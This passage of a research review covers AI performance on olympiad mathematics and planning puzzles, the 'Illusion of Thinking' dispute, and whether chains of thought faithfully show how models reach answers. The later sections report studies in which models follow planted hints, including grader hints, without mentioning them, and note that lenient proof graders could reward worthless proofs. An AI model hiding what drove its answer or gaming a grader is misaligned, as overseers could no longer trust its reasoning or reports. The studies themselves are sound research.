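The mathematician Terence Tao argued that such gaps make comparisons with students unreliable. He imagined a team leader who lets six students work on a problem together, submits only their best solution, and quietly withdraws the team if none is good enough. Under those conditions, students who might normally miss a bronze medal could reliably win gold. A comment on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* adds that no formal rules governed AI entries in 2025, and that companies can keep their failures private, whereas students' zeros are public. The IMO confirmed only that Google's proofs were correct, not how the system had produced them.

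*Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* counters that AI systems can run many attempts at once in real use, and that nearly all students would still score zero with most of the advantages Tao lists. That seems right about usefulness, but Tao's objection still holds against the narrower claim that the systems matched a gold medallist under the same conditions.

### The problem both systems missed

The task in Problem 6 is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that exactly one square in each row and each column is left uncovered. The answer is 2,112. A 2 by 2 grid needs two tiles and a 3 by 3 grid needs four, and adding two tiles for each further increase in size would give 4,048. That pattern fails at the 4 by 4 grid, which needs only five tiles, with one in the middle and four around it like a pinwheel.

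No language model found that number, let alone a proof, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). OpenAI's model submitted nothing. Alexander Wei, who led the project, said the model "knew" it had no correct solution. If so, it had improved on the models from March, which nearly always claimed to have a correct solution.

### What changed in four months

Part of the jump came from the choice of problems. On a difficulty scale devised by Chen, who also coaches the US team, the five solved problems rated between 5 and 25, and Problem 6 rated 50. The IMO usually has two hard problems, but this one had a single, very hard problem. Deep Think had already solved a USAMO problem rated 30 by May, so Epoch AI concluded that the contest revealed little about new capabilities. It was more impressed by the systems' reliability, since each had one submission per problem and solved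 five without a logical gap.

Publicly available models did much worse on the same problems. In an assessment by MathArena, the testing project of Balunovic and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest among them, with 31%, or about 13 points. That was short of bronze, but Gadgil (2025), in *AI for Mathematics*, took it to mean that the model was smarter than he was, and perhaps smarter than most working mathematicians. Gemini solved Problem 3, the hardest of the five, in at least one of four tries. No public model solved Problem 1, the easiest for people.

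Each of those tries was the best of 32 drafts. OpenAI could take a vote among o1's answers on the AIME because each answer is a single number, but that doesn't work for proofs. MathArena instead had the model compare its drafts in pairs, in a knockout tournament. If one draft in ten is sound on average, a set of 32 contains at least one sound proof about 97% of the time, but the model still has to recognise it, and if there is only one, it has to win five comparisons in a row to be selected.

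| Chance that the model prefers the sound draft in one comparison | Chance that it wins all five |
|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

A modest gain in judging proofs can therefore produce a large gain in the final score. The MathArena team said the tournament had improved results considerably. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved a full gold-medal performance with only a harness to organise its work. Epoch AI notes that nobody had independently verified the claim, but it fits other evidence that existing models already had much of the necessary ability.

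The other change was in training. DeepSeek could train R1 on mathematics by comparing each final answer with a known one, but proofs have no answer key. A developer can instead have a second model grade proofs against a marking scheme and use the grade as the reward, but the grader has to be strict. If o3-mini had been the grader, a model could have earned about 20 points out of 42 for proofs that people considered nearly worthless, and it would have learned to write more of them. OpenAI and Google have not explained how they dealt with this problem, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from better rewards and how much from more computation.

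Grading remained difficult for models in 2026. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 flawed proofs by taking correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and planting errors that should lose a definite number of points. Two human experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models agreed with the human grades as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The models did better when they had to argue for every possible grade from 0 to 7 and then judge those arguments repeatedly, spending more effort on doubtful cases.

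### Near-perfect and perfect scores in 2026

On the 2026 USAMO, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, or about 40 points out of 42. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. These figures appear in Section 6 of hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's own report. Grading followed MathArena's method, in which three leading models mark each proof and the lowest mark counts. This guards against one lenient judge, but not against an error that all three overlook. In Anthropic's test, two of the three judges were also Anthropic models. Grading bias could shift a score by a few points, but it can hardly explain the rise from less than 5% a year earlier.

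The IMO of July 2026 provides better evidence because its organisers graded the proofs. Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the social media company Xiaohongshu, each scored 42 out of 42, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants did. The companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit within a set time. Xiaohongshu said the rules prohibited human help. These conditions address some of the complaints about 2025. Deedy Das, an investor, reported that four other models had also scored 42, though he ran that test himself.

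Olympiad proofs have also become cheap. In Petrov and colleagues' test, one attempt at all six problems with o1-pro cost about $57 and earned 1.2 points. In 2026 a DeepSeek model produced a gold-level set of proofs for 12 cents, according to Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026). Cline, which makes a coding tool, ran the test itself, with graders who did not know which model had written each proof. It warns that a retry or a small change to the prompt can alter the result. Each problem is worth a sixth of the total, so such variation is unsurprising.

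### Whether the criticism still holds

*Proof or Bluff?* had supported the common criticism that reasoning models had learned to produce right answers without sound arguments. The later results refute this criticism for olympiad problems. The problems were new, and expert graders at the IMO accepted the arguments themselves. A model that only guessed answers could not write a correct proof, though a correct proof doesn't reveal how the model found it.

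The models' proofs often differ from people's. On Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO, a person can see that removing one line along the side of a triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, but Google's and OpenAI's systems needed paragraphs of algebra to prove it. On the geometry problem of the 2025 USAMO, all nine correct solutions relied on long calculations. Relying on calculation may be a weakness on problems where the calculations become unmanageable, but it does not make the proofs less valid.

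In 2025 Epoch AI objected that the five solved problems needed little creativity. That objection is harder to maintain after 2026, when the two Chinese systems solved every problem on the exam. Contestants evidently found that exam harder, since the threshold for gold fell from 35 points to 29.

The type of problem is a more lasting limitation. Every olympiad problem has a solution that a talented teenager can find in a few hours, and contestants know that the statements they must prove are true. Marcus argued in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that the skills olympiads test are far from the most important in research. He also dismissed as "pure fantasy" a forecast that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. His point about skills is reasonable, but his dismissal of the forecast looks much too confident now that AI has settled the Jacobian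 conjecture.

Wrong proofs that read well are the more practical concern, since in real work nobody may know in advance whether a claim is true. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with BrokenArXiv, a benchmark that asks models to prove statements that recent research has refuted. On the August 2026 problems, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, sometimes did.

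Someone still has to check the proofs that models claim to have found. The graders for *Proof or Bluff?* read solutions 528 times to score 11 models on six problems. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helped organise a test of AI on research problems, told Scientific American that grading an AI-written solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". A computer can check proofs written in Lean, but Dekoninck and colleagues note that these are considerably harder for models to write, and that some systems built to write them cost more than $50 per problem.

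## Controlled puzzles and the "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

A model that can prove olympiad theorems should also be able to solve a school problem or a children's puzzle. From 2024 on, several groups of researchers tested this by changing one feature at a time in problems with simple rules, such as the names, the numbers, the vocabulary or the length of the solution. A large drop in score after a trivial change suggests that a model relies on having seen similar problems. The best-known of these studies, Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" (June 2025), reported that reasoning models fail completely beyond a certain level of difficulty, and it started a dispute over what the failures meant.

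### School problems with an irrelevant sentence

Apple researchers had already run a test of this kind in October 2024. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the collection of school-level word problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. The researchers filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 problems that need the same steps as the originals. They also wrote versions with extra conditions, and versions with a sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

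In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another problem, the shopping came to $291 at current prices. The problem included the detail that prices had been 10% lower the year before, so o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

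| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o scored 32 points lower on problems with the irrelevant sentence than on versions with only new names and numbers. The drop for o1-preview, a reasoning model, was 15 points, about half as large. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and do not reason logically.

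The evidence from new names and numbers is weak. A score of 96% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so o1-preview's drop of 3.3 points could be chance. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new problems tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of those 8 cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions, though they do not share those assumptions.

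The drop in accuracy when an irrelevant sentence is added is far too large to be chance, but some of the added sentences are odd. One problem asks how much more the bread costs than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a person might well assume the donation is supposed to matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test people on the problems.

Later models seem harder to distract. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added irrelevant context to questions for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Their average accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points, and by at most 0.6 when they reasoned before answering. Individual answers changed, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. The questions were different from the kiwi problems, so the figures are not directly comparable with o1-preview's.

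### Planning with the words disguised

In Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a target arrangement and may only move a block that has nothing on top of it. The puzzle is part of PlanBench, a set of planning tests that researchers at Arizona State University have used on language models since 2022. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) gave o1-preview 600 Blocksworld puzzles about a week after the model's release. Each puzzle had three to five blocks and a solution of 2 to 16 steps.

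They also used "Mystery Blocksworld", which has the same puzzles but different words for the actions and relations. In case that version was in the training data, they made another that replaces those words with random strings.

| System | Plain words | Disguised words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B, the best chat model | 62.6% | 0.8% | – |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
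| Fast Downward, ordinary planning software | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Changing the names in a puzzle makes no difference to a solver that works only from the rules, such as Fast Downward, which took about a quarter of a second per puzzle whatever the wording. o1-preview lost nearly half its score when the names changed, while chat models lost almost all of theirs, so o1-preview depended much less on familiar vocabulary. It cost $42 per 100 puzzles, compared with 65 cents for GPT-4o.

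o1-preview's score fell to 24% on 110 larger puzzles that were written in plain words and needed at least 20 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 puzzles impossible by changing the goal. The model correctly labelled 27 of these impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

Models have since become much better at planning. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp created 360 new and much harder tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

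| System | Solved with plain words (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning software | 234 | 234 |

Disguising the tasks by removing their meaningful words reduced the number Gemini 3.1 Pro solved by only 6%. Its chains of thought show that it often recognised the disguised domain, for example identifying a puzzle as Sokoban from its structure. Recognition can't explain most of its success, because in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks when they were disguised. It needed many more tokens for the disguised versions, and all the models used far more computation than the planning software.

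At least one language model still plans less reliably when a puzzle's terms change but its solution stays the same. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026), the model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0% as the terms in Blocksworld puzzles were gradually renamed.

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 97% on Mystery Blocksworld for Gemini 3 Flash but only 33% for GPT-5.4, lower than o1-preview's score. GPT-5.4 probably ran with its reasoning switched off, since it averaged 28% over four PlanBench tasks while the older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. Reasoning at length seems to matter a great deal here. According to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), the reasoning model QwQ-32B typically needs 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a disguised puzzle.

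### Apple's four puzzles

For *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) chose four puzzles with simple rules because they wanted problems whose difficulty they could raise step by step. They distrusted exam scores, partly because of possible contamination on the 2024 AIME.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle is a version of Blocksworld.

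| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Size at which reasoning models had mostly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi, n discs | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 discs (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping, n checkers per colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 per colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing, n pairs | Grows roughly in line with n | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocksworld, n blocks | Grows roughly in line with n | 30 blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with the chat model DeepSeek-V3. They analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move.

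On the easiest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the right solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did clearly better. On the hardest, both kinds scored zero, although the reasoning models reached zero at somewhat larger puzzle sizes. Giving both kinds the same total number of tokens did not change this pattern.

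Two other results surprised the researchers. The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got harder but shortened near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. The shortening was clearest in OpenAI's o3-mini. The models also did no better when the prompt contained an algorithm for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

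### Whether the models ran out of room

The most widely discussed reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written mostly by Anthropic's model Claude Opus. It argued that a long list of moves may not fit within a model's output limit, and quoted a model that stopped partway through a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long".

The first version of the comment assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would put the limit at about seven discs, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. At about 10 tokens per move, the finished list takes 2,550 tokens for 8 discs, 10,230 for 10 and 40,950 for 12, so the corrected comment puts the limit at 12 or 13 discs.

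That greatly weakens the argument, since the models failed at 8 or 9 discs. Lawsen now suggests that they stop early to save space. This may happen in some cases, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the models usually failed by making an illegal move, about 40 or 50 moves into the 255 needed for 8 discs. A model that stopped only to save space would have written a correct but incomplete list of moves.

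*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output limit more directly by having Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt the puzzle in short stages, each starting where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently with about 8 or more discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving the same discs back and forth without making progress.

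### The arithmetic of a long solution

Another possible explanation is that small errors add up. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, a list of m moves is entirely right with probability pᵐ. A ten-disc puzzle takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the whole list would be right about 36% of the time (0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36).

| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
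|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a constant error rate per move makes accuracy appear to collapse suddenly. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of solving the puzzle falls from 73% with five discs to 8% with eight. A steep fall in accuracy as discs are added is therefore not evidence that the model's reasoning breaks down at some threshold.

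Accumulating errors may also explain why supplying the algorithm did not help. The method for the Tower of Hanoi is famous, so the models probably already knew it but could still make mistakes carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the less familiar Checker Jumping gave the same result. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle searches for a solution by trying moves and backing out of dead ends, and writing out that search can take many more steps than the solution itself.

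They also object that random sampling of tokens doesn't explain the failures, since DeepSeek-R1 failed at about the same point when it always chose the most probable token. That rules out errors from sampling, but the most probable token can itself be wrong, and one such mistake is enough to make a long list incorrect.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rate per move, however, must have risen with the number of discs, perhaps because longer puzzles leave more positions to keep track of. A model that typically makes its first mistake around move 50 gets about 98% of moves right. At that rate, it should solve only about half of all five-disc puzzles, which take 31 moves (0.98³¹ ≈ 53%), but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them.

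The formula explains River Crossing even less well, because the difficulty there is finding legal moves at all. A model that was right on 98% of moves would complete an 11-move crossing 80% of the time, yet Claude failed the three-pair puzzle by about the fourth move.

The formula also doesn't explain why the chains became shorter. One possible reason, which nobody in the dispute tested, is that models trained like DeepSeek's learn nothing from problems they always fail, so they would not learn to keep working on puzzles far beyond their ability.

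### River crossings that nobody can solve

Lawsen's strongest objection was that some of Apple's puzzles had no solution. With three seats in the boat, River Crossing is impossible for six or more pairs. The original experiments included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 discs. They point out that the models they tested were already failing with three pairs, a solvable case, so the main result for this puzzle stands for those models.

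Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions. It had little trouble with two seats, the version in which the models Apple tested had failed, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and four seats. Those larger puzzles have a long but simple solution. One pair can row each of the others across in turn, making 99 trips over and 98 back. Every actor always travels with their own agent, so nobody breaks the rule.

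The model did worst with five pairs and three seats, where few sequences of moves work. A puzzle's size is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty, which also weakens Apple's plan to raise difficulty by adding pieces. Shojaee and colleagues partly accept this and now use size only to compare a model's results within one puzzle.

### A program in place of the list

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the 32,767-move solution for 15 discs. The models nearly always wrote a correct program in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen acknowledges that the number of trials was small.

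A correct program shows that a model knows the method, but many textbooks contain the same program, so the model may have remembered it. Shojaee and colleagues compare answering with a program to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration. They wanted to know whether a model can carry out a procedure reliably on its own, and asking for a program does not test that. For practical purposes, Lawsen has the better case, because anyone who needed 32,767 moves would want a program.

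Long lists of moves, like the early olympiad proofs, do show that a model may not detect its own mistakes. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small Qwen model that attempted a seven-disc puzzle without reasoning. It made an illegal move at step 23, continued with more illegal moves, and reported the puzzle solved at step 63, although seven discs need at least 127 moves.

### A million moves, one at a time

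Later in 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* prompted an attempt at a far longer version of the same puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. At 99.99% accuracy per move, a single list of that many moves would almost never be free of errors. Even a 50% chance of an error-free list would require fewer than one mistake per 1.5 million moves on average.

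The system generated one move at a time. For each move, it sampled answers until one led the others by a fixed number of votes, k, and it discarded answers that showed signs of a problem.

The effect of the voting is easy to calculate. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, that votes are independent, and that all wrong votes agree. The right move then wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ).

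If p is 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the model solves the whole puzzle about 34% of the time. A lead of four leaves about one error per 100 million moves and raises that chance to 99%. As with exam answers, voting fails wherever the model usually produces the same wrong move.

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) notes that a task of this depth would be catastrophic for a model working alone, so the result does not contradict Apple's finding about single lists. It shows that a system can make long solutions reliable without a better model, as long as someone knows how to divide the task. The Tower of Hanoi is easy to divide, but many real problems have no obvious way to be split up.

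### Newer models without such help

Single models have also improved. La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, working alone, solved 73% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles of various sizes, and 91% when it could translate them into a formal language for planning software. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, the leading models wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps.

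These results are strong evidence against a fundamental barrier at the point where the models Apple tested failed, but they do not rule out a limit on harder puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed about a third of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, and it sometimes used up its limit of about 65,000 reasoning tokens.

### How people would do

Shojaee and colleagues, Lawsen, and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did not test people on the puzzles, so their results don't show whether the models fell short of human performance. Many readers assumed that the models did. Marcus wrote about the study by Shojaee and colleagues for the Guardian under the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". A child can solve a small Tower of Hanoi with real discs, but that is much easier than the models' task because the discs show the current position and make illegal moves obvious.

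For a closer comparison, people would have to write out every move without using any discs. They could solve the puzzle with a simple rule, alternating between moving the smallest disc to the next peg, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it. At two seconds per move, ten discs would take 34 minutes. Errors would add up for people too, so someone who got each move right 99.9% of the time would produce a perfect list in only about one attempt in three.

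Taking away people's paper as well would make the comparison unfair to them, because a reasoning model can write down the position after each move in its chain of thought, while a person would have to remember where all ten discs were. Most people would probably lose track well before move 1,023. A careful person with paper could check each position and correct a mistake before going on, so a useful human baseline would record both how many people finish and how often they notice their own mistakes.

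## Whether the written reasoning shows how the model solves a problem

OpenAI introduced o1 as a model that "thinks before it answers". It compared the model's chain of thought to a person thinking for a long time about a difficult question, and said that o1 learns to recognise its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one fails. OpenAI also suggested that the chain could let people "read the mind" of the model, provided it was legible and faithful. A faithful chain gives a true account of what led to the answer. High scores cannot show that a chain is faithful, because a model could reach the right answer by one method and write down a different method.

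In *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) object to calling a model's intermediate text "reasoning" or "thinking". They consider it hard to establish whether a model reasons like a human, so they ask whether a reader can follow the text logically, step by step, to the solution. They argue that nobody has shown this for large models, whose intermediate text runs to many pages of ambiguous prose.

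R1-Zero's "aha moment" is one of their examples. They argue that a person who says "aha" may be reporting a sudden change of mind, but the only difference to the model's next step is one more token in its input. This is a good reason not to treat the word as a report of an insight. The token can still affect what follows, though not necessarily through its meaning. Similarly, the base model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave better answers when it began with "Alright".

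Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw a model's answers but could not check them. Showing the chain of thought, or a summary of it, made people more likely to accept the answers, including the wrong ones.

### Mazes with the wrong working

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the content of the written reasoning matters, using a task in which a program can check every step. They trained small language models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. For the written reasoning, they used the output of A*, a standard search algorithm, which lists each cell it considers and each cell it has finished with.

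The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes and their solutions alone. They gave a second model the correct A* list for each maze as well. For a third, they shuffled the lists, so each maze had its correct solution but the A* list from a different maze.

| Training data | New mazes of the same kind solved | Valid working among correct solutions | Cave-like mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
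| Correct working | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Working for another maze | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on irrelevant working did slightly better than the one trained on correct working, and both did far better than the model trained with no working. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the solutions then raised the first two models' scores to 99.5% and 89.6%. In models trained with correct working on a different type of maze, the same reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions with valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

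Mixing correct and shuffled lists gave worse results than using either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues therefore suspect that consistent written reasoning helps a model whether or not the reasoning is meaningful.

These results show that, at least in a small model, a chain of reasoning can be useful without being meaningful. They are weaker evidence about o1 or R1. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and had never read human text, so they had no earlier understanding of the words in their reasoning. The researchers also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and got largely similar results, but they acknowledge that those results are harder to interpret because the model's earlier training is unknown.

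In larger models, meaningless text helps much less than written reasoning. LaMDA gained nothing from a row of dots in 2022. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 907 fairly easy competition problems. When it had to answer immediately, it solved 45%. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt raised this to 51%. Repeating the problem five times worked equally well, and extending the numbers to 3,000 brought no further improvement. With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, the model solved 90.6%, so the filler produced about an eighth of the gain that reasoning did.

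### Hints that a model uses but does not mention

A chain of thought may leave out what decided the answer, even when its content matters. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, or grading code that accepted only A. They compared each model's answers with and without the hint. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

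*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer with no sign that the model had been told what to choose. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not seem to be the reason for the omission.

Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to the suggested one. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

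| Hint | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

R1 acknowledged the hint 74.8% of the time, nearly twice as often as in Anthropic's test. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. Another method of classifying the same chains raised R1's rate to 94.8%. These percentages depend too much on the hint and the classification method to measure a fixed property of a model. Still, in all of these results, some chains omit something that changed the answer.

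The final answers shown to users mentioned the hint much less often than the chains did, at 28.6% compared with about 87.5% in a rougher count based on keywords. For GPT OSS 120B, the figures were 0% and 93%. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short answer may just omit most of the working.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) describes models that were asked "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?", and answered "Yes" to both with a plausible argument each time. The models were probably biased towards one answer first and then produced an argument for it. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against relying on chains of thought as explanations, and reports that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI presented them as a way to interpret a model.

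Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out an influence is different from giving a false account. No short text can include everything that influenced a large network, so a chain may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes. Given 16 attempts at each question, a small Google model mentioned the professor's hint at least once about 90% of the time. For hints in hidden data or visual marks, extra attempts hardly raised this rate. Zaman and Srivastava also found that chains that never mentioned the hint could carry part of its effect on the answer.

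The distinction is sound, but if a chain leaves out the decisive influence, it does not much help someone reading only that chain that another attempt might have mentioned it.

### Working that the model cannot do without

The hints in these tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore tested what happens when a model needs written steps to use a hint. The researchers chose mathematics questions that the model had failed ten times out of ten, with whole-number answers that were hard to guess, and then gave it one of 131 clues.

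One clue gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056. To identify clues that required a chain of thought, METR asked the models to solve each clue on its own, without writing out any steps. If a model gave the right answer no more than 1% of the time, the clue counted as needing written steps.

In 21,272 attempts with such clues, METR found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly left out both the clue and the main steps of working it out. When METR counted a chain as faithful only if it mentioned the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with difficult clues.

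The same chain can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it saw these numbers in a dream, works out that 8 × 2 is 16, and adds 7 to get 23. The chain is false about where the numbers came from but shows the calculation that produced the answer. METR therefore recommends treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad more than as a narrative. A chain that only explains an answer can omit the real cause without affecting the answer, but one that the model needs for a calculation has to contain the intermediate results in some form.

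METR's result applies to fairly narrow conditions. The researchers used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and they excluded clues that the models could not reliably solve. They used OpenAI's o3 to judge whether the chains were faithful and checked by hand only those it flagged as unfaithful, so they could have missed unfaithful chains that o3 judged faithful.

There is also a theoretical reason long calculations need writing. Nearly all language models are transformers, which compute each token by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the upper layers can return to the bottom only as a written token. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the text.

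Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, put numbers on this limit. They count simple operations, such as additions, that have to happen one after another between two written tokens. For Google's small Gemma 3 1B model, the maximum is

4,370 + 8 × log₂(number of tokens in the text).

The limit is 4,450 consecutive operations with 1,024 tokens and 4,490 with 32,768 tokens, so giving the model 32 times as much text to read adds at most 40. Writing 1,000 tokens, by contrast, lets the model run the whole stack 1,000 times, for a maximum of more than four million consecutive operations. The filler numbers provide room for more calculations in parallel but hardly any for a longer sequence, which may explain why they gave Claude Opus 4.5 only a modest boost.

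The limit explains why a model has to write something, but not why people can understand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think chains of thought are readable mainly because models first learn to predict human text, and that much heavier reinforcement learning could make them less readable. A different design could also remove the need for words by feeding the model's internal numbers back into its first layer.

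### How much a model can do without writing

*Think Fast* (June 2026) used more than 30,000 questions to measure how well models do when they have to answer immediately. It reports a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. To calculate it, researchers estimate how long each question would take a person, fit a curve relating that time to the model's success rate, and find where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, so a model with a three-minute horizon may take only a second or two to answer.

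The result for GPT-5.5 was 3.0 minutes. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* applied the method to OpenAI's newer model and gave a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes. The prompt required Astra to give its final answer as the first token, and the test recorded no hidden reasoning tokens.

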